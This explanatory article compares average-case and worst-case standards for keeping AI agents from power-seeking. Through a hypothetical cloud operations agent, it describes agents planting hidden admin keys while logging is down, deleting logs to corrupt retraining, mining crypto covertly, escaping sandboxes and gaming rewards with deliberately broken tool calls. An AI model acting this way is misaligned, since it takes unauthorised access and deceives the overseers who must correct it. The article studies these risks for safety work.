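# Worst-case and average-case standards for preventing power-seeking in AI agents

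## What power-seeking is, and why the choice of standard matters

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Power-seeking is an agent's attempt to gain or keep resources, access or influence that its developers and users did not grant. Researchers worry about it because an agent with more power than it was given may be hard to correct or switch off. People who want to prevent power-seeking also have to decide what counts as success. An average-case standard limits how often power-seeking occurs across the inputs an agent is likely to receive. A worst-case standard requires that it never occur on any input in a stated set, even a rare one.

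### Agents, and what they may not take

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used systems by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, requires four properties. The system has to work with little human oversight, break a high-level goal into steps, change things through tools instead of merely conversing, and cope with vague instructions and new tasks. In practice that meant at least three tool calls in a row without help, and write access to a computer. The index uses words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, without implying human-like intention, and the same caution applies to "seek".

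A chatbot mostly does harm through a person who acts on its output, for instance by running faulty code it wrote, whereas an agent can run the code itself. People also tend to supervise an agent less once it is deployed. The AI Agent Index website grades autonomy on a five-level scale, from level 1, where the user operates the system, to level 5, where the user only observes it. It puts business agents at levels 1 to 2 during design and 3 to 5 once deployed.

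In one task from *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a test that puts language models in charge of a Linux machine, the agent has to set up remote login so that it accepts only cryptographic keys. If the agent also added its own key to the administrator's account without being asked, that would be power-seeking, because it could then log back in as administrator at any time. If the instructions had told the agent to add that key, the same command would have been an ordinary part of the task.

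Azarm and colleagues work out the minimum access a task needs and flag anything beyond it. This usually gives the same result as defining power-seeking by what access people granted, but not always. A careless company may give an agent access to all its servers for a job that needs one folder. Or a job may be impossible without a password that nobody issued, and the agent finds the password itself. Under the definition based on granted access, only the agent that found the password has sought power, even though its job required it.

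Mistakes do not count as power-seeking, even expensive ones. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals from the company. A real case of damage without theft occurred at Amazon's cloud business. According to The Standard's *Amazon's cloud unit was hit by at least two outages*, which relays a Financial Times report, engineers let an AI coding tool change a system, and the tool deleted and recreated the environment, which interrupted a customer-facing service for 13 hours. Amazon blames access controls that its staff misconfigured. The tool did not gain any access in either account.

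An agent can also have the wrong aim without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity only to town A when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system becomes a power-seeker only if it also, for example, hacks into extra computers to plan its deliveries or resists when engineers try to take it off the grid.

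Clear cases of power-seeking have already occurred. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes an agent that tried to mine cryptocurrency without authorization while an Alibaba-affiliated team was training it. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* reports that the team found the mining was neither requested in the prompts nor required for the task, so it counts as power-seeking under either definition. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models broke out of their isolation during internal security tests and entered another firm's systems.

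Other cases are harder to classify. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* also lists incidents of unauthorized access at Google, Meta and Anthropic, which those companies traced to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet. An accidental connection doesn't authorize a model to use it, so the misconfiguration explains how a model got out but not whether it sought power. Meta's model went on to exploit a flaw in an outside service and change another company's internal systems. It may have mistaken those systems for part of the exercise, but if it recognized the boundary and crossed it anyway, that looks much more like power-seeking.

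### Why power is useful for so many goals

Money, computing time and staying switched on would help an agent with almost any goal, whether it is looking for a cancer drug or routing electricity. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Carlsmith points to an OpenAI experiment in which simulated players of hide-and-seek, rewarded only for hiding or finding, learned to seize the blocks and ramps in the room and lock them in place. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful, and disputes that mathematical theorems about power-seeking show otherwise. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guaranteed getaway, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The objection is mainly to the claim that agents would pursue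 power to the point of disempowering humanity, and an agent would need a much weaker motive to keep a spare key. Carlsmith notes that few people find it worthwhile to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, while most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. These points are compatible, and together they suggest that whether an agent seeks power depends on what else it values and how easily it can get power in its situation.

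### Inputs, and how often they come

An agent's input is everything it receives before it acts: instructions, files, the results its tools return and the state of its surroundings.

We can think of each customer who brings a pharmacist a prescription as an input. Over a year, most customers bring repeat prescriptions for a few dozen common drugs, and a handful bring something the pharmacist has never seen. The pharmacist's deployment distribution is all of these inputs and how often each occurs. If the pharmacist trained in a quiet village and then takes a job at a city hospital, the mix of inputs changes, which is called distribution shift.

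A forged prescription is an adversarial input, an input someone chose because it makes the system fail. The forger knows what pharmacists check and writes the prescription to pass. Forgeries may be one prescription in a hundred thousand this year, but that rate may not hold next year if one works and other people hear about it.

Machines also handle unfamiliar inputs badly, often without any outward sign. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes speech recognizers that learned from clean recordings, do very badly on noisy ones, and remain highly confident in their wrong answers. In a hypothetical example, a cleaning robot trained on factory floors is moved to an office, where it may use chemicals that ruin the place or wash a pet with soap because it has never seen one before. Amodei and colleagues therefore want a system to perform well often after such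 a shift, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

### Average case and worst case

Computer scientists have long judged methods by both their average and their worst case, and sorting a list shows the difference. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, compares the first item with each of the others. It puts the smaller items on one side of the first item and the larger ones on the other, then does the same to each side until nothing remains to split.

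Quicksort needs about 11,000 comparisons on average to sort 1,000 items in random order. If the list is already sorted and quicksort splits it around the first item, every other item lands on the same side, so each split reduces the list by only one item. Sorting then takes 999 comparisons, then 998, then 997, and so on, for a total of 499,500, which is about 45 times the average. With a million items, the ratio is around 20,000.

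A random shuffle of 1,000 items almost never comes out in order, so the slow case barely affects the average. But people often give computers sorted lists, and the average for shuffled lists is a poor guide to speed in an office where half the lists arrive alphabetized. An adversary who wanted to stall the office's server would send only sorted lists.

Calculating the worst-case figure requires no assumption about how often each input occurs, only a set of permitted inputs (here, all orderings of 1,000 items), and the result holds whoever picks the list. But it can make a good method look bad. Forms of quicksort are still in everyday use despite the slow worst case, and a programmer worried about sorted lists can pick the reference item at random so that no particular ordering is reliably slow.

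Both standards are harder to apply to agents than to sorting methods. A slow sort wastes time but still delivers the list, whereas an agent that has given itself an administrator's key may be able to use it for months. Anyone can work out quicksort's worst input by hand because the method is a few lines long, but nobody can yet do the same for a large language model acting on a company's servers.

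### The operations agent

Suppose a company lets an agent run its cloud systems. The agent does 10 million tasks a year, such as restarting failed services, enlarging disks, renewing certificates and managing accounts. In 1,000 of those tasks, it could give itself lasting access that nobody would notice right away. For example, it might be replacing the administrators' keys while the logging service is down for maintenance, when an extra key would go unnoticed until the next audit. These 1,000 tasks are its dangerous inputs, meaning only that the agent could give itself such access, whether or not it does.

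If the agent took the option every time, it would still behave well on 99.99 percent of its tasks, and a company that required 99.9 percent would accept it. The company could tighten the standard to one incident in 10 million tasks, but that would still allow the agent to take lasting access once a year on average. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the agent could do with that access.

A worst-case standard that covered all of the agent's possible work would allow no power-seeking, even in tasks that this year's work doesn't include. The company might buy a competitor and connect its servers, which would be a distribution shift. An outsider might plant instructions in a support ticket that the agent reads, which would be an adversarial input. The standard is easy to write into a contract, but it is hard to show that an agent meets it, since nobody can list all the possible inputs,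 let alone test them.

Must a developer or an outside assessor show that an agent would never seek power, on any input, before telling the company that it won't? Or is it enough to show that the agent is very unlikely to do so in actual use?

### Where the question came from

The question took shape over about five years and did not at first center on power-seeking. In May 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, published a short post called *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016). It defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that nobody is willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles an hour in a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. Machine learning normally scores a system by its reward, a number that measures how well it did. Christiano proposed scoring the probability of a catastrophic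 failure separately from the total reward if no such failure occurs, so that a system could no longer make up for a catastrophe with high reward at other times.

The post also counts an episode as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people had a right to expect it to cope with them. Christiano assumes that some way of behaving avoids catastrophe in every environment. A commenter pointed out that this assumption fails if the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, because some environments produce the disaster regardless of what the agent does. A worst-case standard of this kind therefore has to judge the agent's decisions, as the first condition does.

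*Concrete Problems*, by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, followed in June 2016. It deals with accidents in general. One of the remedies it reviews for systems that learn by trial and error is to train them for worst-case performance, or for a low probability of very bad performance, instead of for the expected total reward. Nobody had yet tested these methods with deep neural networks.

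The paper also comes close to discussing power-seeking in a passage on penalizing influence. Amodei and colleagues suggest it would be better if the cleaning robot never carried a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. They considered penalizing "empowerment", a measure of how precisely an agent's actions control its future surroundings, but found that it doesn't measure how large the agent's effects are. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes scores at most one bit, because the agent can only press it or not.

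By early 2018 Christiano had narrowed the worst-case problem to malign failures, in which a system uses its competence against what people want. Benign failures, which are simply mistakes, could be left to ordinary engineering. This narrowing was important to his hope that worst-case guarantees are achievable, since no one expects a system that never makes mistakes.

Carlsmith's 2021 report, written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, focuses on power-seeking itself. It sets out a six-step argument that advanced agents could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith put the probability of this at about 5 percent, then raised it to more than 10 percent a year later. The report's definitions distinguish an agent that would not seek power on any physically possible input from one that does not seek power on the inputs it actually receives.

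## Stating the standard: which inputs, and how often

A language model's output is usually partly random, so an agent may behave differently when it gets the same input twice. Let p(x), the elicitation probability of x, be the probability that the agent seeks power when it receives input x. If the operations agent faced the same key replacement 1,000 times and added a key for itself 20 times, p(x) for that input would be about 2 percent.

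A developer who sets a standard has to decide which inputs it covers and how large p(x) may be on them. The table lists six possible standards, roughly from weakest to strongest. In the formulas, D(x) is the share of the agent's real work that consists of input x, r is the agent's average rate of power-seeking over that work, and ε and δ are small numbers the developer picks.

| Standard | Requirement | Formula |
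|---|---|---|
| Average rate | Power-seeking is rare over the deployment distribution | r = Σ D(x) · p(x) ≤ ε |
| Confident bound | The evidence makes it very likely that the average rate is low | Pr(r ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ |
| Received inputs | No power-seeking on any input the agent will in fact receive (the set R) | p(x) = 0 for every x in R |
| Dangerous inputs | None on any dangerous input, whether or not it ever arrives (the set Z) | p(x) = 0 for every x in Z |
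| Possible inputs | None on any physically possible input (the set P) | p(x) = 0 for every x in P |
| Adversarial inputs | None on any input that an adversary can choose (the set C) | p(x) = 0 for every x in C |

### Rates over real use

At 10 million tasks a year, an ε of one in 10 million means an average of one event a year. If the events are independent, about 37 percent of years will have none and about 26 percent will have two or more. For a 99 percent chance of a year with no events, a company would need a rate of about one in a billion. The acceptable rate therefore depends on the number of tasks, and an agent that is safe enough for a small firm may not be safe enough for a company that uses it a thousand times as much.

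The average also puts only a loose limit on any single input. If r is at most ε, we can conclude only that p(x) is at most ε/D(x) for a particular input x. If ε is one in 10 million and an input comes up once in 10 million tasks, that limit is 1, which any probability already satisfies. The dangerous inputs together make up one task in 10,000, so the rate on them can be up to 10,000 times the overall rate. To keep the agent from seeking power on more than 1 percent of dangerous inputs using only an overall average, the company would have to set ε at one in a million.

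An assessor can't observe r directly, so they have to infer it and may get it wrong. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Here, "unlikely" can cover both how often the agent would seek power and how sure the assessor is of that figure.

The two can come apart badly. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure that the operations agent seeks power at most once a year, but thinks that otherwise it takes every dangerous option it gets. The expected number of events is then at least 50 a year (5 percent of 1,000), even though the assessor can honestly report 95 percent confidence in a rate of one in 10 million. A confident bound therefore doesn't guarantee a low expected rate unless the assessor also limits how bad the remaining 5 percent could be. (In classical statistics, "95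 percent confidence" means something else again: that the test method would wrongly pass an agent above the limit at most 5 percent of the time.)

### The inputs an agent will in fact receive

In the 2021 report, Carlsmith defines the standards by sets of inputs and doesn't specify rates. A system is "practically PS-aligned" (PS means power-seeking) if it doesn't engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input it will in fact receive. It is "fully PS-aligned" if it doesn't do so on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of our universe. Misaligned power-seeking is power-seeking that the designers didn't intend and that comes from problems with the system's objectives.

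Carlsmith's argument for existential risk depends on the practical version. Its third premise is that advanced agents that would not seek power in unintended ways on "any of the inputs they'd encounter if deployed" will be much harder to build than agents that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith gives this a probability of 40 percent, assuming that people can build advanced agents and have strong incentives to, and restates the premise there in terms of practical PS-alignment. Showing that every agent must fail on some conceivable input therefore wouldn't refute the argument. Carlsmith expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult, but the premise doesn't depend on that.

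The practical version is still a worst-case standard, but it covers a much smaller set of inputs. If the operations agent behaves well on 9,999,999 of 10 million tasks but keeps a spare key on the other because of a flaw in its aims, it is not practically PS-aligned.

Practical alignment depends on the job as well as the agent, so the company can achieve it in two ways. It can make the agent safe on more inputs, or it can keep the unsafe inputs from arriving, for example by forbidding key replacements while the logging service is down. But a distribution shift, such as one caused by the purchase of a competitor, can end practical alignment without any change to the agent. Full alignment wouldn't depend on anyone's ability to predict or control the inputs. For that reason, though Carlsmith ultimately cares about practical alignment, he considers full alignment very desirable and regards an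 agent that would seize power in some possible circumstances as a red flag.

A developer also has to decide whether to count inputs from training as well as deployment. The agent that tried to mine cryptocurrency did so during training, so a standard that covers only deployment would have missed it. Carlsmith points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that dangerous inputs can come up before deployment if a training environment gives the agent a way to escape. But some deployed agents may never receive a dangerous input, because people oversee them closely enough to block any attempt at power-seeking.

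### Dangerous, possible and adversarial inputs

In this later essay Carlsmith asks for less than in 2021. The agent only has to be safe on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, the overlap of R and Z. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* repeats this standard and compares such an agent to an image classifier. Doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool the classifier, but it may still be reliable enough to use, since strange failures need not matter if the inputs that cause them never come up. The comparison is limited because an agent with a stolen key can use it to get more, while mislabeling one picture doesn't help the classifier mislabel the next.

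The dangerous-input standard in the table is stricter than that, because it also covers dangerous inputs that will never arrive. The operations agent would fail this standard if it would take over a hospital's network given the chance, even if no hospital ever hires the company.

An input's text doesn't always show whether it is dangerous. The same request to replace the administrators' keys is dangerous when the logging service is down and much less so when it is running. If nothing the agent receives shows whether the service is running, the agent can't adjust its behavior to the situation, so p(x) must be the same in both cases.

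The set of physically possible inputs is enormous. It excludes changes to the laws of physics, but it includes Carlsmith's example of a bridge in Indiana being hit by a nuclear bomb, an asteroid 10 kilometers wide and a bolt of lightning in the same millisecond. The definition covers only information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended. Editing the numbers inside a neural network doesn't count as an input because it changes the system itself. Similarly, nobody expects a soldier to remain loyal after arbitrary brain surgery.

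The standard also doesn't require the agent to know what to do on every possible input, or to share all its designers' values. The agent could shut down in a controlled way, or ask a person, whenever it receives something its designers didn't plan for. An operations agent that was useless in an asteroid strike could still be fully PS-aligned, as long as it didn't use the strike to take over the servers.

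How much an adversarial standard requires depends on the adversary. An outsider who can only write support tickets controls a small part of the physically possible inputs. If the adversary can choose anything that reaches the agent through its intended channels, C is the same set as P, and the adversarial standard is the same as full alignment. The standard is stronger than full alignment only if the adversary can also tamper with the agent itself. Carlsmith sets aside hackers who hunt for special inputs or alter a model's weights (the numbers inside its neural network) as a problem of misuse. A company can't set them aside so easily, because any hostile support ticket someone sends is an input its agent will receive.

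Adversaries also make averages much less useful, because they can change how often an input arrives. If an adversary can send the agent's worst input every time, the average rate of power-seeking becomes the rate on that input. To keep the average below ε whatever the adversary sends, p(x) has to be below ε on every input the adversary can choose. Even a small p(x) may not be enough if the adversary can keep trying. If p(x) is 0.1 percent on some input, an adversary who sends it 5,000 times has a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

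### Which standards imply which

If an agent never seeks power on a set of inputs, it never seeks power on any subset of them. So full alignment implies safety on the received inputs, on the dangerous inputs, and on whatever an adversary can send through the intended channels.

But the received-input standard and the dangerous-input standard don't imply each other. Suppose the operations agent tries to copy a password file that it doesn't have permission to read. The attempt can't work, so the input isn't dangerous, but the agent still violates the received-input standard because it sought power on an input it received. An agent that would take over the hospital's network on some dangerous input fails the dangerous-input standard, even though it may never seek power on any input it receives.

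If p(x) is zero on every input in the deployment distribution, the average rate is zero too. But even when the agent is perfectly safe, an assessor may not have enough evidence to put a confident bound on that rate.

Requiring p(x) to be exactly zero is also a little unrealistic. Language models normally give every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so they could eventually produce almost any sequence of commands. A more workable rule is that p(x) must be at most some tiny number τ on every input in the set. The average is then also at most τ, whatever the mix of inputs. If τ is one in a billion, the operations agent has at most a 1 percent chance of seeking power in a year of 10 million tasks, even if the mix of tasks changes completely, as long as every task comes from the set. A limit on the average over this year's tasks gives no such guarantee if the mix changes.

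### Two agents that trade places

Suppose the company can choose between two versions of the operations agent. Agent A oversteps in one task in 10,000, spread evenly over all its work. Agent B oversteps on 10 percent of dangerous inputs and never on other inputs.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking events a year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Average rate over all tasks | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
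| Events a year on dangerous inputs | 0.1 | 100 |
| Rate on dangerous inputs | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |

Agent B's average rate of power-seeking is a tenth of agent A's. If the company allowed one event in 50,000 tasks, B would pass and A would fail. If it instead allowed one event a year on dangerous inputs, A would pass easily and B would fail. Both agents fail every standard that requires power-seeking never to happen, so the company can't use those standards to choose between them.

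The choice depends on how bad the events are. Nearly all of A's are minor events, such as trying to open a locked file or taking extra computing time that shows up on a dashboard, in situations where A can't get lasting access unnoticed. All of B's are serious events, in situations where the access may last for months. If a serious event is more than about ten times as bad as a minor one, the company should prefer A. A hidden administrator's key seems more than ten times as bad as a failed attempt to open a file, so choosing by average rate would give the company the wrong agent here.

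The overall average also can't show that A is this harmless, because an agent that took every dangerous option and no others would have the same average.

The company could fix this without a worst-case standard by limiting the average over dangerous inputs alone, which would rank A and B correctly. Which inputs to count and whether to allow rare failures on them are separate decisions. People who object to averages sometimes object only to including too many harmless tasks. A limit of one event a year on dangerous inputs would still be an average-case standard, and whether it is strict enough depends on whether the company could recover from that event.

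### Which failures count

Christiano narrows the problem to malign failures, so "never" means never failing malignly. Suppose an administrator tells the operations agent to make sure the team never gets locked out again, and the agent misreads this as permission to add a key of its own. It gains access that nobody granted, but the failure isn't malign because the agent misunderstood the instruction. If the agent instead waits until the logging service is down and adds a key to stay in control, the failure is malign because the agent is using its competence against the company.

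An outsider's attack can cause either kind of failure. A support ticket that convincingly imitates an administrator may trick an honest agent into handing over access. That is a benign failure in Christiano's sense, even if it harms the company. The same ticket might also trigger a hidden aim the agent already had.

Carlsmith notes that for any system, some physically possible input will deceive it or lead it to a catastrophic outcome. No one can therefore require an agent never to make a benign mistake, so full alignment rules out only behavior that comes from problems with the agent's objectives.

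The line between a plain mistake and a malign failure isn't always clear. Imagine a system that predicts what a person wants and then searches for the plan that best fits its prediction. A small error in the prediction is a plain mistake, but the system then uses all its ability to pursue a goal the person doesn't have, which is close to a malign failure. Carlsmith has no rigorous way to separate bad objectives from other causes of unintended behavior, and suggests that we could, if necessary, drop the distinction and look only at unintended or catastrophic behavior. That would be easier to assess, since a log shows that the agent added a key but may not show why. But it would make "never" much harder to achieve, since plain mistakes would also count. A company could reasonably limit the rate of all unauthorized access, whatever the cause, and require "never" only for malign failures.

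### Chance in the agent and chance in training

The probabilities so far describe what one agent does. But training is also partly random, so a developer who runs it twice can get two different agents. Suppose 99 training runs out of 100 produce an operations agent that never seeks power, and the remaining one produces an agent that takes every dangerous option. Before training, the developer should expect 10 events a year (1 percent of 1,000). The developer should also expect 10 events a year from a different training method that always produces the same agent, if that agent takes 1 percent of its dangerous options.

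The expected numbers are equal, but the risks are very different. With the reliable method, the company gets about 10 events every year and has a fair chance of catching one and correcting the agent. With the erratic method, it most likely gets none, but has a 1 percent chance of 1,000, all from copies of the same model. The reliable method is safer if the company can survive a few events but not hundreds. If a single event would be a disaster, the company should prefer the erratic method, because it has a 99 percent chance of producing none. Anyone who sets a standard of "less than 1 percent" therefore has to specify whether that means 1 percent of actions or 1 percent of the models that training might produce.

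### Reasons for assuming the worst

People give several reasons for assuming that whatever can go wrong will go wrong, and the reasons support different standards. Perhaps the best reason is that something may be searching for the failure. Suppose a misaligned agent proposes plans, and ten clever people check each plan for tricks. Even if only one plan in a million would get past them and do serious harm, a capable agent will look for that plan rather than choose at random. Closing half of the gaps in the checks may achieve almost nothing if the agent can use the other half. In this situation it makes sense to require a strong argument that no gap exists, or that the agent couldn't find one.

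The same reasoning doesn't hold for training, which adjusts a model step by step to improve its score and doesn't search for a model that will betray its developers. Training could well be capable of producing a model that would pass every test and then seek power, but that model can't do any harm if training never produces it. The risk depends on how common such models are among the likely results. If half of the models that training might find are safe, the developer has about a 50 percent chance of getting a safe one, which is a terrible risk but far from certain failure.

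So a pessimist about training has to argue instead that most of the models that would score well are misaligned. People can dispute this by trying to estimate that proportion. But to answer a worry about an agent that searches for gaps, they have to show that the gaps are absent or out of its reach.

The number of training runs matters too. If each run has one chance in 1,000 of producing a dangerous model, then after about 700 runs there is an even chance that at least one has. Developers may also discard models that fail their tests and keep training until one passes. The tests remove models that misbehave openly, so dangerous models that hide their misbehavior make up a larger share of those that remain.

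Small risks can also add up across different kinds of failure. Someone might bribe a person who labels the training data, or an intern might corrupt the data by accident. Each is unlikely, but if there are 100 such possibilities, all independent and each with a 1 percent probability, the chance that at least one happens is about 63 percent. This is a good reason to work through unlikely failures one at a time, though not to treat each one as certain.

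Researchers sometimes assume the worst because it produces more general solutions. Cryptographers design codes as if someone were reading every message, although usually nobody is, because a code that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. Christiano takes a similar approach to machine learning in *My research methodology*. Whether a training method leads to an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction may depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. Christiano therefore looks for methods where nobody can tell a plausible story of how they would lead to such an AI, however those facts turn out. This worst case ranges over how machine learning might work, not over an agent's inputs, so it is not a test for a finished agent. An assessor examining a particular agent can often find out some of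 the facts that Christiano leaves open.

Finally, researchers may concentrate on bad scenarios because their work makes the most difference there. Suppose the chance of disaster, P, falls along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as safety research advances. A little extra progress then reduces the risk in proportion to P(1 − P). That product is 0.25 when P is 50 percent and about 0.01 when P is 1 percent, so the same work does about 25 times as much good in the first case. By this calculation, people who think disaster unlikely should work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, while people who think it nearly certain should work on scenarios that are better than they expect. The argument can help people decide what to work on, but it is not evidence that a particular agent will seek power.

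## Deciding whether a good average is enough

An agent that seeks power once in 10 million tasks might be acceptable or far too dangerous, depending on how much harm one failure can do. A low average failure rate is enough if people can easily correct each failure. In 2021 Christiano described a "low-stakes" setting where this is true because no small number of decisions matters much. People in this setting care only about the agent's average behavior over a period much longer than they need to collect new data and retrain it. Christiano proposed solving this easier problem first, and did not suggest that every use of AI is low-stakes.

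### The bound on total loss

Suppose an agent makes T decisions in a row. Let U_t(y) be the value people can expect if the agent produces output y at step t and an aligned agent, one that acts as people intend, makes every later decision. Let ρ (rho) be a limit on how much one decision can change that value, so U_t(y) − U_t(y′) is at most ρ for any two outputs y and y′.

Since the definition puts an aligned agent in charge afterward, ρ measures only damage that later good behavior can't repair. If the operations agent restarts the wrong service, an aligned agent can fix that within minutes, but it can't recover a customer database if the operations agent has erased the only copy.

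The delay k is the number of decisions the agent makes before people can retrain it on the results of a given decision. With k = 1,000, the agent makes its 5,000th decision after training on the results of its first 4,000. Christiano's target is a total loss that exceeds an aligned agent's by at most a fixed constant times ρk√T, written O(ρk√T). Dividing by T limits the average excess loss per decision to a constant times ρk/√T, so making this limit ten times smaller takes 100 times as many decisions.

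We take ρ to be 1 and ignore the constant. The operations agent does about 1,140 tasks an hour, so if k = 1,000, the company retrains it after a little under an hour.

| Decisions (T) | Limit on total loss, ρk√T | Limit per decision | Limit per decision using ρ√(kT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 | 0.03 |
| 10 million (one year) | 3.2 million | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 100 million (ten years) | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.003 |

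At 1 million decisions, the limit per decision is 1, which is the most any decision could lose, so the bound rules nothing out. By 100 million, the limit is 0.1. The last column comes from online learning, the theory of systems that keep learning while they make decisions. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) shows that for losses with a suitable shape, the best possible guarantee grows with √(kT) instead of k√T, so a long delay weakens the guarantee much less.

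Companies can already retrain a model several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trains its coding model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The operations agent would do about 5,700 tasks in that time.

### Why retraining can deal with distribution shift

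Suppose the company buys a competitor and the agent mishandles the new servers. If the agent had to behave well from the first task, its developers would have needed to anticipate those servers. In a low-stakes setting, they can train it on the new tasks as they arrive, and each failure in the meantime causes a loss of at most ρ.

The losses from each decision add up to the total loss. Suppose an aligned agent would produce 100 units of value over three decisions. The real agent's first decision lowers the expected value to 99, its second changes nothing, and its third lowers it to 98.5. The three losses are 1, 0 and 0.5, which add up to the total loss of 100 − 98.5 = 1.5.

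Let y_t be the agent's actual output and y*_t the output an aligned agent would choose. Then U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) equals U_t(y_t), because U_t assumes aligned behavior from the next step on. When we add up the losses U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t), the middle terms cancel, leaving the difference between aligned behavior throughout and what the agent actually did. So training that keeps the sum of single-step losses low also keeps the total loss low.

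Theorems in online learning can limit that sum for any sequence of inputs, even one that an adversary picks, but they need the loss to be convex. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl. If w is the current setting of the model's weights, u is any other setting and ∇ℓ(w) is the slope of the loss at w, convexity means that

ℓ(w) − ℓ(u) ≤ ∇ℓ(w) · (w − u).

When the loss is shaped like a bowl, the slope at the current setting limits how much better any other setting could be. If the slope is zero, no setting is better. A neural network's loss has many valleys, so the slope can be zero even though a far better setting exists elsewhere. The operations agent could end up with weights that still lead it to take a key on some tasks, even though no small adjustment would improve its score.

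Theorists can drop the assumption of convexity only under conditions far from practice. Orabona asks readers, as an exercise, to prove that some randomized method, given unlimited computing time, keeps the total loss to roughly √(dT ln T), where d is the number of weights. With a billion weights, that limit exceeds the agent's maximum possible loss until T reaches about 24 billion, which would take the operations agent 2,400 years. In *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control*, Chen, Minasyan and colleagues (2021) prove a bound for neural networks that learn by ordinary small adjustments, but only if the layers are enormously wide and the weights stay near their random starting values. For a network that can fit any ten data points, the formula requires more than 10^24 neurons in each layer, ignoring constants.

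Christiano concedes the point about convexity but expects something like the bound to hold in practice. If training gets stuck, he argues, it gets stuck for aligned and unaligned agents alike, so the fair comparison is with the best agent that training can find. Anyone who proposes a way to align agents also has to explain why an aligned agent isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one. This argument seems reasonable for everyday competence but is weaker for rare power-seeking, because only one task in 10,000 is a dangerous input and training gets little information from so few examples.

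Some newer evidence also suggests that retraining can't keep working indefinitely. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, repeatedly trained language models on a sequence of eight languages and measured after each cycle how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. All the models, which had between 5 million and 314 million weights, eventually learned it more slowly. The smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million weights only after the seventh. Leading models are far larger, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds the problem less serious when the data changes gradually. A developer could also start again from an earlier copy. The evidence is therefore a reason to check that retraining still works after several years, but only a weak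 reason to doubt it in the first year.

A more immediate problem is that the argument relies on a correct score for every decision. Cursor at first threw away training examples in which its model had called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because it then got no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, which worked because someone had noticed the behavior and the model could not interfere with the fix.

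### One decision that nobody can undo

Suppose each of the operations agent's 100 million tasks over ten years is worth one unit, so 100 million units are at stake. If a single decision can destroy the company, ρ is 100 million instead of 1, and ρk√T is 10^15, or 10 million times the amount at stake. Even the tighter formula gives more than 300,000 times the amount at stake. No agent could lose that much, so every agent meets the target, including one that ruins the company on its first day.

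*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) makes a related point about averages. Suppose an agent that makes T decisions has a 1/√T chance of causing a catastrophe on each one. That chance is one in 1,000 if the agent makes a million decisions and one in 10,000 if it makes 100 million, so the average looks better the longer the agent works. But the chance of getting through every decision without a catastrophe is about e^−1000 in the first case and e^−10,000 in the second. A standard for catastrophes therefore has to keep the total chance small over the agent's whole working life.

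An agent can't learn to avoid such decisions by trial and error without first making them. Plaut and colleagues let it ask a mentor instead. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, the agent can become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also have to do useful work.

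These results are encouraging for an agent that doesn't know what is safe. They are less useful against power-seeking, because a misaligned agent may avoid asking the administrators precisely because it knows they would object. An agent also won't know to ask about a key replacement if nothing it receives shows that logging is down.

Successful power-seeking breaks the low-stakes assumption partly because it may be irreversible. An agent with a hidden administrator's key can make more keys, copy itself to other machines or lock out the staff, and putting an aligned agent in charge afterward may not undo any of that. Christiano's definition of low stakes explicitly excludes such cases by requiring that AI systems be unable to seize resources from people quickly.

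The second is that the agent can corrupt the retraining meant to correct it. The operations agent runs the servers that store its own logs. If it takes a key and deletes the log entry, the next round of training will treat the task as a success and may make the agent more likely to do the same again. The delay k then has no upper limit, however often the company retrains.

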